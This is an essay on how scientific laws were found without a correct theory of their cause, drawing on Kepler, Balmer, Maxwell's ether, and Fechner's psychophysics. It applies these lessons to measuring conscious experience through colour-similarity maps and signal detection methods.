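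Part of Kepler's method resembles the self-correction in thermometry. To plot the orbit of Mars, he needed to know where the Earth was at each observation, but the Earth's orbit was also uncertain. Mars returns to the same place in its orbit every 687 days, so he picked observations that far apart. Mars was in the same place in each, but the Earth was not. He could therefore use Mars as a fixed point to correct the Earth's orbit, then use the corrected orbit to plot that of Mars.

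Several of Kepler's assumptions were wrong. He thought the solar force pushed planets sideways along their paths, and he looked for the third law because he expected God to have arranged the planets in harmonious proportions. The same expectation had earlier led him to wrongly explain the planets' spacing by nesting the five regular solids inside one another. The Titius–Bode rule, a simple number sequence for planetary distances, later failed too. It put a planet at 19.6 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, and Uranus was found at 19.2, but it put the next one at 38.8, and Neptune is at 30.1. The patterns people still teach are mostly those that survived, so judging by them alone would overstate how well data lead to laws.

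Isaac Newton explained Kepler's laws in 1687. The third is simplest for a circular orbit. A planet on a circle of radius *a* accelerates towards the centre at 4π²*a*/*T*². If the Sun, of mass *M*, attracts it with an acceleration of *GM*/*a*², where *G* is a constant, then setting the two equal gives

*T*² = (4π²/*GM*) *a*³.

Newton also corrected the law. The planet pulls on the Sun as well, so *M* should be *M* + *m*, where *m* is the planet's mass. Jupiter has about a thousandth of the Sun's mass, so its *T*² should fall short of *a*³ by about 0.1 per cent, which is roughly the discrepancy in the figures above. The planets pull on each other too, so no orbit is exactly an ellipse. Nobody using only Kepler's laws could have predicted these small departures.

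### Balmer's four lines

Hot hydrogen gives out light at a few sharply defined wavelengths, called lines. Physicists first tried to fit the lines to simple ratios, like those of a string's overtones. According to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Johann Jakob Balmer* (2008), Arthur Schuster showed in 1881 that this approach was inadequate. Four years later Balmer, a mathematics teacher at a girls' school in Basel, found a formula that matched the wavelengths.

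Balmer, in *Note on the Spectral Lines of Hydrogen*, started from Anders Ångström's measurements of just four lines. He looked for a common factor and found that the wavelengths were 9/5, 4/3, 25/21 and 9/8 of 364.56 nanometres. These fractions look irregular until one rewrites the second as 16/12 and the fourth as 36/32. The numerators are then 3², 4², 5² and 6², and each denominator is smaller by 4. So the wavelength is

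λ = *h* *m*²/(*m*² − 2²),

where *h* = 364.56 nanometres and *m* is 3, 4, 5 and so on. For *m* = 3 this gives 656.208 nanometres, and Ångström had measured 656.210. For *m* = 4 it gives 486.08, against a measured 486.074.

Balmer's formula also gave a fifth line, at 396.965 nanometres, which he had never heard of. A colleague, Eduard Hagenbach, told him that Hermann Vogel had already measured one at about 396.9, along with others further into the ultraviolet that also fitted closely. Balmer had not used these lines to build the formula, so they were a better test of it than the original four, which it might have fitted by coincidence.

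Balmer had no theory of what happens inside hydrogen, but he assumed that the lines belonged together and that whole numbers would connect them. He also had to decide whose measurements to believe. Different observers' data implied values of the constant *h* in his formula from 364.38 to 364.78, a spread of about one part in 900, whereas the formula matched Ångström's lines to within one part in 40,000. He took the close match as evidence of Ångström's skill, so he was also using the law to judge the data.

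He also guessed that replacing the 2 in his formula with another whole number, *n*, might give further series of lines. Physicists did find such series, but not where his formula puts them. With *n* = 3 and *m* = 4 it gives 833 nanometres, and the real line is at 1,875. The version that works is Johannes Rydberg's,

1/λ = *R*(1/*n*² − 1/*m*²),

where *R* is a constant. When *n* is 2 the two formulas are identical, so Balmer's lines gave him no way to choose between them.

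In 1913 Niels Bohr explained the pattern by proposing that the electron in a hydrogen atom can only have certain energies, equal to −13.6/*n*² electronvolts for *n* = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and that the atom gives out light when the electron drops to a lower level. A drop from level 3 to level 2 releases 13.6 × (1/4 − 1/9), or about 1.89 electronvolts, which corresponds to light of about 656 nanometres. Balmer's constant had been just a number that fitted the measurements. Bokulich and Bocchi point out in *Kuhn's '5th Law of Thermodynamics'* that Bohr's formula ties *R* to the mass and charge of the electron, Planck's constant and the speed of light.

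Bohr could also say where the pattern should change. Others had assigned some lines to hydrogen, but he attributed them to helium that had lost an electron, for which *R* should be four times as large. Alfred Fowler objected that the measured ratio was 4.0016. Bohr replied that the nucleus moves slightly as the electron goes round it. He allowed for this with essentially the same correction Newton had made for Jupiter, and got 4.00163.

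### Kuhn's doubts about the road from measurement to law

In "The Function of Measurement in Modern Physical Science" (1961), Thomas Kuhn argued that cases like these are unusual. He wrote that the road from law to measurement "can rarely be traveled in the reverse direction", because researchers normally need to know what regularity they are looking for, and design their instruments to detect it, before they can find it in numbers.

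Part of the reason is that measurements never quite match expectations. Scientists have to decide when a mismatch is small enough to ignore, and Kuhn thought there was no general rule for this. Bokulich and Bocchi cite his examples that spectroscopists might expect agreement to six or eight digits, while agreement within a factor of ten could count as reasonable in the theory of stellar magnitudes. Someone with no idea what law to expect can't tell whether a scatter of points is a law obscured by bad apparatus or no law at all.

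*The Pendulum as a Social Institution* (Bloor, 2016) discusses Kuhn's main illustration, which comes from chemistry. John Dalton proposed that elements combine as whole atoms. If so, the amounts of oxygen that combine with a fixed amount of carbon should be in simple ratios, and they are. Carbon dioxide contains twice as much oxygen per gram of carbon as carbon monoxide does. But a chemist who records composition by percentage finds that carbon dioxide is about 73% oxygen and carbon monoxide about 57%, which doesn't suggest a factor of two. The earlier data were also inconsistent. Dalton's theory showed chemists which ratios to calculate and which experiments to improve, and only then did the measurements become consistent. Kuhn called this a self-fulfilling prophecy and meant it as a description of how good science works, not as a criticism.

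Kepler's case fits Kuhn's view fairly well, because he had a theory that directed him to the relevant quantities, even though much of it was false. Balmer's case is harder for Kuhn. The prevailing theory, which was based on acoustics, had led people in the wrong direction, and Balmer succeeded by ignoring it. Ångström did need the wave theory of light to obtain wavelengths at all, but that is a theory of the measuring procedure rather than of the atom. Thalos (2023), in *The Logic of Measurement*, opposes Kuhn's view and argues that establishing a quantity by measurement is in an important sense prior to theorising about it, though not always earlier in time.

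I think these cases suggest that people can find laws without a correct theory of the cause, as long as they have trustworthy measurements and some idea of the form a law might take.

 Kuhn said "rarely", so Balmer's success does not refute him, but it does show that the exceptions can be important.

Anyone hoping to find similar laws of experience therefore needs good data. Worden (2025), in *Consciousness, Self and Language*, compares the field to the study of motion before Newton, when friction hid the laws of motion on Earth and the planets offered a cleaner case. He suggests that certain meditative states, in which people report awareness with little else going on, might play the same role as the planets. One weakness of the analogy is that researchers know about these states only from descriptions people give afterwards, whereas Brahe could measure the position of Mars to within a couple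 of minutes of arc.

### Fechner's law and whether sensation is a quantity

In 1860, the German physicist Gustav Fechner made the first serious attempt at a numerical law of experience. He built on Weber's finding that the smallest difference people can notice between two stimuli is roughly a constant fraction of the stimulus. Someone who can only just tell 102 grams from 100 can only just tell about 1,020 grams from 1,000.

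Fechner added the assumption that every just noticeable difference is an equal step in sensation. With steps of 2%, it takes 35 of them to get from 100 grams to 200, and another 35 to get from 200 to 400. Each doubling of the weight therefore adds the same amount to the sensation, which makes the relation logarithmic:

*S* = *k* ln(*I*/*I*₀),

where *S* is the strength of the sensation, *I* that of the stimulus, *I*₀ the weakest stimulus a person can detect, and *k* a constant.

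Testing Fechner's law involves the same circularity as testing the mercury thermometer. Fechner could measure *I*, but to check the law he would also have needed independent values of *S*. Luchetti (2024), in *Epistemic circularity and measurement validity in quantitative psychology*, argues that Fechner's way of dealing with this problem relied on the idealisation that human beings share a common physiology. Luchetti still regards the law as a successful first step in a longer process, much as Chang regards early thermometers.

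In the 1950s the psychologist S. S. Stevens instead asked people to assign numbers to how strong a stimulus seemed. Their answers fitted a power law better, with the reported sensation *S* proportional to the stimulus intensity *I* raised to some exponent. For brightness the exponent was about 0.33, so doubling the light raised the reported brightness by about a quarter. For electric shock it was about 3.5, so doubling the current made the reported sensation about eleven times as strong.

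Relabelling the scale of sensation turns Fechner's law into Stevens's. If *S* is *k* ln *I*, then replacing every *S* with e^(0.33*S*/*k*) gives *I*^0.33, and all the sensations stay in the same order. The laws differ in which steps in sensation they treat as equal, and data on which stimuli people can tell apart do not settle which is right. Air thermometers had the same problem until Thomson connected temperature with work and heat, but nobody has found a comparable connection for sensation.

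Others doubted that there was anything to measure. William James objected that a feeling of pink is not a portion of a feeling of scarlet in the way that a foot is a portion of a yard. In the 1930s a British committee of physicists and psychologists spent years debating whether sensation is measurable, without reaching agreement. The physicist Norman Campbell held that fundamental measurement needs an operation that works like addition, such as laying rods end to end, and sensations seem to have none. *Norman Campbell's Theory of Fundamental Measurement* (Reese, 1943) described the attack as "particularly vigorous". Stevens responded by defining measurement much more loosely, as any assignment of numerals to things according to rules.

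Michell (1997) argues that this definition let psychologists avoid the question. Anyone who claims to measure an attribute has two tasks: to show that it is quantitative, and to construct a procedure for measuring it. Michell thinks psychologists since Fechner have mostly worked on the second task and neglected the first.

Campbell's demand seems too strict if it means we must be able to add sensations together directly. Temperature is a quantity, yet combining two buckets of water at 20 degrees does not produce water at 40. This reply does not answer Michell's complaint, but experiments can address it. Suppose listeners hear a tone in each ear and say only which of two such combinations is louder. If each ear contributes a fixed amount to the total, then a change that makes the left tone louder must make the combination louder whatever the right ear hears, and more complicated orderings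 must hold too. Experiments can contradict these predictions without anyone assigning a number to a sensation. Willem Levelt and colleagues found good support for addition in 1972, while Gerd Gigerenzer and Gerhard Strube reported violations in 1983.

Reading Fechner's law as a law of experience has another difficulty. If a light meter's random errors grew in proportion to the brightness of the light, its just noticeable differences would also be a constant fraction of the stimulus, and Fechner's reasoning would give it a logarithmic scale of "sensation". The law may therefore describe how well a system distinguishes stimuli, whether or not the system feels anything.

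### From amounts to structures

Chalmers proposes a programme for connecting data on brains and behaviour with data on experience, which he calls first-person data. Researchers would first collect individual links, such as which brain activity goes with which visual experience. They would then look for general principles that cover many links at once, as Kepler replaced long tables of planetary positions with three laws. Finally, they would look for simpler principles that underlie the general ones. The programme does not depend on measuring the amount of a sensation, but Chalmers acknowledges that researchers lack a good formal language for recording first-person data.

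Similarity is one candidate for that language. People may be unable to say what orange looks like, but they can say that it looks more like red than like blue. With enough such judgements, researchers can draw a map in which similar colours lie close together. Kleiner (2024), in *Topics in Mathematical Consciousness Science*, describes a growing body of "structural" research that represents experiences with mathematical spaces of this kind instead of verbal descriptions. He adds that the field had no explicit definition of a mathematical structure of experience before his own proposal.

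Genji Kawakita, Masafumi Oizumi and colleagues used such maps in a 2025 paper, *Is my "red" your "red"?* They collected similarity judgements for 93 colours (4,278 pairs) from more than 400 people with typical colour vision and more than 200 colour-blind people. They then removed the colour labels and had an algorithm look for the pairing of two groups' maps that best preserved the distances within each. The usual method, checking whether both groups give similar ratings to the same pairs, assumes that one group's red corresponds to the other's. There are about 10¹⁴⁴ ways to pair the colours, and a random pairing would get about one colour right on average. Between groups of people with typical vision, the algorithm matched colours correctly, such as red with red, but it could not align their map with that of the colour-blind participants.

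If the map of colours had been perfectly symmetrical, like an unmarked wheel, the algorithm would have found many equally good pairings. The result therefore suggests that each colour has a distinctive place among the others, and that people with typical vision largely share the arrangement. It does not rule out that two people with the same arrangement experience every colour differently.

In 2009 Gijs Brouwer and David Heeger compared such maps with brain activity by scanning people who were looking at eight hues. They could identify the hue most accurately from activity in V1, the first visual area of the cortex. But similar colours did not produce the most similar patterns of activity there. They did in two later areas, V4 and VO1, where the patterns followed the order of the perceived colours. A brain area can therefore carry a lot of information about colour without responding most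 similarly to colours that look alike. Comparing structures can reveal this difference, but simple decoding can't.

A good structural match could explain why orange looks closer to red than to blue, and why colour-blind people judge similarity differently. Researchers could also test the match, much as Balmer's formula was tested on a fifth line, by fitting it on some colours and then using brain activity to predict how people would judge other colours.

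However, it would be easy to find a match that means very little. The mathematician Max Newman pointed out in 1928 that if we are free to choose the relations, we can impose any structure on any collection with enough members. For any 93 brain states, someone could define a "distance" that reproduces the colour map exactly. Kleiner examines how this problem affects consciousness science. A match is informative only if researchers have independent reasons for using a particular neural distance, such as its ability to predict which colours a person will confuse.

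Even a match that meets this condition does not explain why there is any experience of colour, or show that everything with the structure has the experience. In a 2024 paper, Kawakita and colleagues applied the same method to colour similarity judgements by the language model GPT-4, and found that its map aligned closely with the map for people with typical colour vision. GPT-4 learned from human writing, so it could have picked up the arrangement of colours without seeing any of them.

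## Maxwell's ether: equations that outlasted the medium

Kepler and Balmer found laws without knowing what lay behind them, but James Clerk Maxwell thought he knew what lay behind his. In 1865 he published equations for electricity and magnetism that physicists and engineers still use. He believed they described the ether, a material that filled all of space and carried electric forces, magnetic forces and light. Physicists now hold that there is no such material. If Maxwell could find lasting laws while being wrong about something this basic, researchers might find laws of consciousness while being wrong about what consciousness is. How encouraging his example is depends on what the idea of the ether contributed to the equations.

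### Why light seemed to need a medium

The ether was unpopular for much of the eighteenth century. The first edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* (1771) called it "an imaginary fluid", as Torretti (2007) recounts in *Getting rid of the Ether*. It came back with the wave theory of light, which Thomas Young and Augustin-Jean Fresnel developed in the early nineteenth century. The mathematician Siméon Poisson tried to embarrass Fresnel by deducing from Fresnel's theory that the shadow of a small disc should have a bright spot in the middle. François Arago looked for the spot and found it.

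Sound needs a medium such as air, and nearly everyone assumed that light waves needed one too. Maxwell set out the reasoning in *Ether*, an article he wrote for the same encyclopaedia in 1878. If someone splits a beam of light in two and brings the halves back together on a screen, some places go dark, though either half alone would light them up. Maxwell argued that two substances can't annihilate each other but two opposite motions can cancel out, so light must be a process in a substance rather than a substance itself. Light also takes time to travel, and Maxwell thought the energy of sunlight had to be in something while it travelled from the Sun to the Earth.

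The medium that carries light could not be air, because light crosses a vacuum and vibrates at right angles to its direction of travel, and air cannot carry such vibrations. Maxwell estimated the ether's density and rigidity from measurements of the heat in sunlight and William Thomson's assumption that the vibrations were no larger than a hundredth of a wavelength. The calculation was sensible, although the ether does not exist. After an editor corrected the arithmetic, it gave a density of about 10⁻¹⁸ grams per cubic centimetre and a rigidity roughly a billionth that of steel.

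The step from "a process" to "a process in a substance" is weak, and Michael Faraday, whose discoveries Maxwell was trying to put into mathematical form, had questioned it in 1846. Faraday pictured electric and magnetic forces as lines running through space, like the curves that iron filings form around a magnet, and he suggested that light might be a vibration of the lines themselves. He wanted "to dismiss the aether, but not the vibration". But he had no equations for the lines and no data to calculate how fast such a vibration would travel.

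### Vortices, idle wheels and the speed of light

In 1861–62 Maxwell published a detailed mechanical model, which Longair (2015) explains in *‘…a paper …I hold to be great guns’*. In this model, space was full of spinning tubes of fluid, or vortices, lined up along Faraday's magnetic lines. The faster they spun, the stronger the magnetism. Neighbouring vortices that spin the same way would rub against each other, so Maxwell put small "idle wheels" between them, as an engineer might between two gears. These wheels were particles of electricity, and their movement along a metal wire was an electric current. If the current in one wire changed, the wheels and vortices transmitted the change to a second wire and drove a current there, an effect Faraday had discovered in 1831.

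In an insulator, including empty space, the wheels could not travel. Maxwell supposed that an electric force could still push them slightly out of place, and that they would spring back afterwards. While the wheels shifted, their movement amounted to a small current, now called the displacement current. This current would occur even in empty space, where nobody had measured one. Because the medium sprang back, it could also carry waves.

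The speed of a sideways wave in an elastic material is the square root of the ratio of its rigidity to its density. In Maxwell's model, both corresponded to quantities measurable with electrical apparatus, so he could calculate the speed without detecting any waves. He took the figure he needed from an experiment that Wilhelm Weber and Rudolf Kohlrausch had published in 1856.

Physicists had two units of electric charge, an electrostatic unit based on the force between charges at rest and an electromagnetic unit based on the force between currents. Weber and Kohlrausch measured how many electrostatic units make one electromagnetic unit. They charged a condenser (a device that stores charge) and calculated the charge in electrostatic units from its capacity and voltage. Then they discharged it through a galvanometer, which responds to the magnetic effect of a current, to measure the same charge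 in electromagnetic units.

Because a current is an amount of charge per second, the ratio of the two units is a speed rather than a plain number. Two parallel lines of equal charge moving side by side illustrate this. They repel each other because like charges repel, but they also attract each other because moving charges are currents, and parallel currents attract. The attraction grows with their speed, and the ratio is the speed at which the attraction would balance the repulsion.

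Weber and Kohlrausch's ratio came to 310,740,000 metres per second. In 1849 Hippolyte Fizeau had measured the speed of light with a spinning toothed wheel and a distant mirror, and got 314,858,000, which is 1.3% higher. Maxwell worked out his result at his country house and had to return to town to check it against the published values. He wrote that "we can scarcely avoid the inference" that light consists of waves in the medium that causes electricity and magnetism.

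The match was impressive because the two measurements had so little in common. Maxwell later remarked that the only use of light in the electrical experiment was "to see the instruments", and that the optical measurement used no electricity or magnetism. Pouillet had similarly found agreement between different kinds of thermometer, but he had set out to measure one quantity in several ways, whereas Weber and Kohlrausch had not been trying to find out anything about light.

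The closeness of the match was partly luck, however. The modern value for the speed of light is 299,792,458 metres per second, so the electrical figure was 3.7% too high and Fizeau's was 5% too high. Léon Foucault's better measurement in 1862 gave 298,000,000, which widened the gap between the electrical and optical figures to about 4%. Maxwell still judged in 1865 that they agreed "sufficiently well". Kuhn thought that no general rule could settle such judgements, and Maxwell made this one with a theory that gave him a reason to expect equal speeds. Gustav Kirchhoff had noticed in 1857 that electrical signals in an ideal wire should travel at about the speed of light, but he was working with forces that act directly across space and did not conclude that light was electrical.

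### Equations without the machinery

Maxwell did not believe that space contained idle wheels. He wrote that the idea might seem "somewhat awkward", and in 1867 he told a friend that his model was to the true mechanism what an orrery, a clockwork model of the planets, is to the solar system. *A Dynamical Theory of the Electromagnetic Field* (1865) left out the machinery and gave 20 equations relating 20 quantities, such as the magnetic force and the electric current in each of three directions. Maxwell still used phrases like "electric elasticity", but asked readers to take them "as illustrative, not as explanatory". He wrote that his conclusions rested on three kinds of experimental fact: the currents that changing magnetism produces, the distribution of magnetic force, and the influence of charged bodies through insulators.

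The speed of light follows in a few lines. Let *k* be the electric force that produces one unit of displacement in a material, and let μ be the material's magnetic coefficient, which is 1 for air. The equations allow waves with the speed

*V* = √(*k*/4πμ).

If *v* is Weber and Kohlrausch's ratio, then comparing the two systems of units gives *k* = 4π*v*² for air, so *V* = *v*. Wheels and vortices do not appear in the derivation.

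The equations also led to a prediction about transparent materials. Putting a material into a condenser increases the charge the condenser can hold by some factor. For non-magnetic materials, this factor should equal the square of the refractive index, which measures how much the material slows light. Maxwell reported in 1878 that Ludwig Boltzmann had found this very accurate for gases. Boltzmann had also tested sulphur crystals, whose properties differ along three axes. The electrical factors were 4.77, 3.97 and 3.81, and the squared refractive indices were 4.58, 3.89 and 3.59. The two sets of values agree to within about 6% and rank the axes in the same order.

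Maxwell could do without knowing the ether's machinery because he had borrowed a method from mechanics that doesn't require it. He compared this to bell-ringers whose ropes go up through holes in the ceiling to machinery they cannot see. By pulling the ropes and recording how they move, the ringers can work out how each rope affects the others. Henri Poincaré later pointed out that if equations of this kind have one mechanical explanation, they have infinitely many. The ringers therefore could not tell from the ropes alone which machinery was above them. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the available evidence fits several incompatible theories.

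Maxwell gave up only the details, though. In *A Dynamical Theory of the Electromagnetic Field* he took from optics, as a "datum", the existence of a medium, and said he meant his statements about the energy of the field literally. An abstract of the paper, which Maxwell submitted in 1864, assumed the medium's existence only "as probable". By 1878 he wrote that there could be "no doubt" that a material substance filled the space between the planets and stars. In the same article he admitted that nobody could explain how its vortices kept spinning without gradually losing their energy as heat. His confidence in the medium seems to have grown even though he could say less about how it worked.

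### From mechanical models to "superfluous"

Many British physicists still wanted a mechanical model of the ether. In 1884 Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, told an audience in Baltimore that the test of understanding a subject in physics is whether we can make a mechanical model of it. Oliver Lodge designed an ether of cogwheels, and George FitzGerald one of paddlewheels and another of wheels and bands. The French physicist Pierre Duhem complained that he had expected the "neatly ordered abode of reason" and found himself in a factory, as Navarro (2022) recounts in *Killed by its own obituaries*.

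Heinrich Hertz was the first to produce and detect Maxwell's waves convincingly, in experiments from 1887 onwards. He made sparks jump across a gap in one circuit and looked for much smaller sparks in the gap of a separate loop of wire. He measured the wavelength by reflecting the waves off a metal sheet and finding the places where the small sparks died away. He later showed that the waves bend in a prism of pitch and can be polarised, like light. Maxwell had described his theory differently in different places, and when Hertz tried to say what it was, he concluded that "Maxwell's theory is Maxwell's system of equations". Hertz did not mean that the ether was unnecessary. In an 1889 lecture he said that electric and magnetic forces could not cross space without it.

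If there is an ether, the Earth should be moving through it as it orbits the Sun at about 30 kilometres per second. Maxwell considered timing light on a journey out and back, but calculated that this motion would change the time by only about one part in a hundred million, too little to detect. He also tried a different method, using prisms, and found no effect. This settled little, because Fresnel had supposed that transparent objects partly drag the ether along with them, which would cancel out the effect Maxwell was looking for.

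Albert Michelson invented an instrument that was sensitive enough. It splits a beam of light, sends the halves out and back along two arms at right angles, and recombines them to form a pattern of bright and dark fringes. Suppose each arm has length *L*, light moves through the ether at speed *c*, and the Earth moves through it at speed *v*. Light that travels along the direction of motion and back takes

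*L*/(*c* − *v*) + *L*/(*c* + *v*) ≈ (2*L*/*c*)(1 + *v*²/*c*²),

while light that travels across it and back takes about (2*L*/*c*)(1 + *v*²/2*c*²). Turning the instrument by 90 degrees swaps the arms, which should change the difference between the two light paths by 2*Lv*²/*c*².

Michelson and Edward Morley used mirrors to lengthen *L* to about 11 metres, and floated the apparatus on mercury so it would turn smoothly. The change should have been about 220 billionths of a metre, enough to shift the pattern by 0.4 of a fringe. In *On the Relative Motion of the Earth and the Luminiferous Ether* (1887), they reported that the actual shift was certainly less than a twentieth of this and probably less than a fortieth. Because the shift is proportional to the square of the speed, the Earth's speed relative to the ether had to be less than a quarter of its orbital speed, and was probably less than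 a sixth.

Physicists had ways to keep the ether despite this apparent refutation. After a cruder version of the experiment in 1881, Michelson had concluded that the Earth drags the nearby ether along with it. The Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz showed that the ether could not flow in the way this required. He preferred a stationary ether, and explained the missing shift by supposing, as FitzGerald had in 1889, that objects moving through the ether shrink slightly in the direction of motion. The Earth would shrink by about six centimetres. By 1904 Lorentz had also introduced a "local time" for moving objects, and no conceivable experiment could detect the Earth's motion through his ether.

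In 1905 Albert Einstein derived the same predictions without an ether from two principles: the laws of physics are the same for all observers in steady motion, and the speed of light does not depend on the speed of its source. He wrote that the "light-ether" would prove to be "superfluous". According to Torretti, the two theories agree exactly in every prediction, so no experiment could have decided between them.

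An earlier experiment of Fizeau's shows how little the data constrained ideas about the ether. In 1851 he measured the speed of light in running water. Fresnel had predicted that water moving at speed *v* carries light along at only a fraction of that speed, 1 − 1/*n*², where *n* is the refractive index. For water this is about 0.44, and Fizeau's results agreed. Fresnel's explanation was that water drags along part of the ether inside it. Lorentz derived the same fraction from an ether that never moves. In Einstein's theory it follows from the rule for combining speeds: if light moves at *c*/*n* relative to the water, its speed relative to the laboratory is

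(*c*/*n* + *v*)/(1 + *v*/*nc*) ≈ *c*/*n* + *v*(1 − 1/*n*²).

Poincaré said that Fizeau's experiment makes one feel one is touching the ether with a finger. Fresnel's formula for the speed of light in moving water was right, but the experiment had not detected an ether.

### What survived, and who could have known

In 1981 the philosopher Larry Laudan used the ether to argue against scientific realism, the view that the success of our best theories shows that they are roughly true. He argued that many past theories were successful even though the things at their centre do not exist. Another of his examples is caloric, which Laplace used to derive the behaviour of gases. Laudan concluded that we can't infer from a current theory's success that the things it describes are real. Philosophers call this the pessimistic argument from past theories.

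Defenders of realism reply that the ether was not responsible for the success of Fresnel's theory of light or Maxwell's theory, because both work just as well without it. *Taking up Space*, by Votsis, summarises this argument. The derivation of 1865 supports it up to a point, since it uses no mechanical model. But the derivation includes the displacement current, without which the equations would not predict waves. No experiment at the time required a current in empty space. Maxwell arrived at it by imagining an elastic medium, so the ether was very useful for finding the theory, even though the finished theory did not need it.

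John Worrall offered a compromise in 1989, called structural realism. He accepts that scientists are often wrong about what the world contains, but thinks that the mathematical structure of their successful theories tends to survive. His main example is Fresnel's set of formulas for how much light a surface reflects. When light hits glass head-on, the reflected fraction is

((*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1))²,

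or 4% for glass with a refractive index of 1.5. Fresnel derived his formulas by thinking about vibrations of the ether, and Maxwell's equations lead to the same ones for electric and magnetic fields. On Worrall's view, Fresnel was wrong about what vibrates and right about how the vibrations are related.

The ether is about as good a case for structural realism as one could find. Torretti notes that James MacCullagh's 1839 equations for a peculiar elastic ether are, suitably reinterpreted, Maxwell's equations for space without charges. Even here, Einstein kept Maxwell's equations but changed the rules for comparing speeds, lengths and times. Other cases are less tidy, such as Kepler's laws, which survived only as approximations.

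Newman objected that anyone can impose a structure on a large enough collection if they are free to choose the relations. This objection does less to show that Worrall's claim is empty, because physicists could measure the electric and magnetic forces in the equations whether or not they believed in an ether. A law of experience would need similar measurements, such as colour judgements that researchers can collect and check without first agreeing on what experience is.

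Structural realism would be more useful if people could tell in advance which parts of a theory will last. Maxwell rightly treated the wheels and vortices as dispensable and insisted that the space around magnets and charges contains energy, but he was wrong about the material medium, whose existence he said was beyond doubt. His confidence was therefore a poor guide to what would last. It would have been better to ask which assumptions the successful predictions needed, and anyone who finds a law connecting brain activity with experience could ask the same.

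Torretti takes up Chang's suggestion that philosophers and historians can contribute to science, and asks whether they could have got rid of the ether sooner. He thinks a critical thinker who knew Faraday's work could have seen by about 1855 that the ether was groundless and superfluous. But he doubts that physicists would have listened, and since most historians think the ether led to fruitful research, he allows that it was "perhaps just right" that it lasted as long as it did. Giving up the ether in 1855 might have delayed Maxwell's equations, because he had not yet thought of the displacement current, but after 1865 physicists could have dropped it without losing any of the equations.

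Votsis attributes the ether's long survival partly to conservatism, but he also thinks scientists had good reason to posit it. A name for an unknown cause acts as a placeholder. People can attach definite properties to it, build theories around it and design experiments to test them. This account fits the years up to 1887 well. Michelson and Morley could calculate an expected shift of 0.4 of a fringe only because they had a definite idea of what the Earth was moving through. The account is less suited to Lorentz's ether of 1904, because by then no measurement could have counted against the ether.

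The usual story, in which Michelson and Morley disproved the ether and Einstein drew the conclusion, is largely a later invention. Navarro traces it to the ether's "obituaries", his name for the early accounts of its death. Einstein first presented the experiment as the trigger for relativity in 1907, reconstructing the history after the event. Michelson wrote in 1928 that he still clung "a little" to the "beloved old ether". The obituaries also changed what the word meant. For Maxwell, the ether mainly served to carry light, and its use as a standard of absolute rest was secondary. Later writers made absolute rest the central issue and said much less about how light travels. In 1920, Einstein reused the word for space-time, which has physical properties of its own.

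Whether the ether exists depends partly on what one means by it, which complicates Laudan's argument. In 1982 Clyde Hardin and Alexander Rosenberg suggested that Maxwell and his contemporaries had been talking about the electromagnetic field, since the field does what they wanted the ether to do. Laudan objected that this makes it too easy to count a past theory as being about something real, because by the same reasoning Descartes, who thought that whirlpools of matter carried the planets round, was really talking about gravity. Laudan seems to be right about Maxwell, who called the ether a "material substance or body" and calculated how much a cubic centimetre of it would weigh.

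## Checking reports of experience against performance

Researchers looking for laws of experience depend mostly on people's reports, so they need a way to find errors in those reports. They usually have people also do a task with right and wrong answers.

In *Calibration in Consciousness Science*, Michel describes a typical experiment. A shape flashes on a screen, followed almost at once by a second image, called a mask, that makes the shape hard to see. The participant presses one button for a square or another for a diamond, guessing if necessary. The words "Seen or guessed?" then appear, and the participant presses a button to answer. This happens about two thousand times. The experimenter knows which shape was on the screen and can mark the first answer right or wrong, but nobody can mark the second answer in the same way.

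Someone who picks the right shape 65% of the time on trials where they say they guessed may have perceived the shape unconsciously. *Consciousness Under the Spotlight* (Jimenez, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar result that Charles Peirce and Joseph Jastrow reported in 1884 after testing themselves. They judged which of two slight pressures on a finger was stronger, and they were right well over half the time even when they felt no difference. In 1956 the psychologist Charles Eriksen objected that reports like theirs might only show how cautious people are about saying that they perceived something.

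### Separating sensitivity from caution

Researchers use signal detection theory to separate how well people perceive a stimulus from how readily they report it. Suppose the task is to say whether a faint flash occurred. The visual system is always active, and its activity varies randomly from trial to trial. A flash adds to this activity, but the total can still be lower than on some trials without a flash. The person therefore has to set a level of activity, called the response criterion, above which to say "yes". Sensitivity, or *d*′, is the distance between the average activity with a flash and the average without one, measured in standard deviations.

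Researchers calculate both from two rates. The hit rate *H* is how often the person says "yes" when there was a flash, and the false alarm rate *F* is how often they say "yes" when there wasn't. Then

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

where *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. With 84% hits and 16% false alarms, the two *z* values are about 1 and −1, so *d*′ is about 2. If the same person becomes stricter, hits might fall to 50% and false alarms to about 2%. The *z* values are then 0 and about −2, and *d*′ is still about 2. The person detects flashes as well as before but reports far fewer of them.

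Experimenters can easily shift a person's criterion for saying "yes". Spener notes in *Consciousness, introspection, and subjective measures* that people say "yes" more readily when they are rewarded for hits and less readily when they are punished for false alarms. She finds it implausible that such incentives switch experiences on and off, so at least some changes in what people report probably don't reflect changes in what they experience.

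Eriksen counted people as conscious of a stimulus whenever their sensitivity to it was above zero. This removes the effect of caution, but it also rules out unconscious perception by definition. In the 1980s Jim Cheesman and Philip Merikle instead put the boundary at the point where people say they are guessing. This allows for unconscious perception, but they admitted that it in effect lets people set their own thresholds.

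### Confidence ratings

Many researchers now combine the two kinds of answer. In a confidence-based procedure, people identify the shape and then rate how sure they are of their answer. In *Confidence in consciousness research*, Michel warns against treating every "guess" rating as a case of unconscious perception. People press the wrong button or get bored, and Michel says that if an experimenter offered him $100 for every "guess", he would give that rating every time, even though what he saw would be the same.

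Researchers look for patterns over many trials. If people are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, this is evidence that they were conscious of the information they used to answer. If they do better than chance on trials where they say they guessed, this is evidence that they perceived something unconsciously. This second kind of evidence is weaker, because cautious people will also say they guessed on some trials where they had a weak experience.

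Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau made the comparison more exact in 2012 with a measure called meta-*d*′. Strong signals usually lead to correct answers, so an ideal observer, who bases confidence on all the information behind each answer, would be good at telling correct answers from mistakes. For any *d*′, researchers can calculate how well the ideal observer would do this. They can also work backwards from how well a person's confidence separates correct answers from mistakes to find the *d*′ at which an ideal observer would do equally well. This value is the person's meta-*d*′. If someone has a *d*′ of 2 and a meta-*d*′ of 1.4, the ratio of meta-*d*′ to *d*′ is 0.7.

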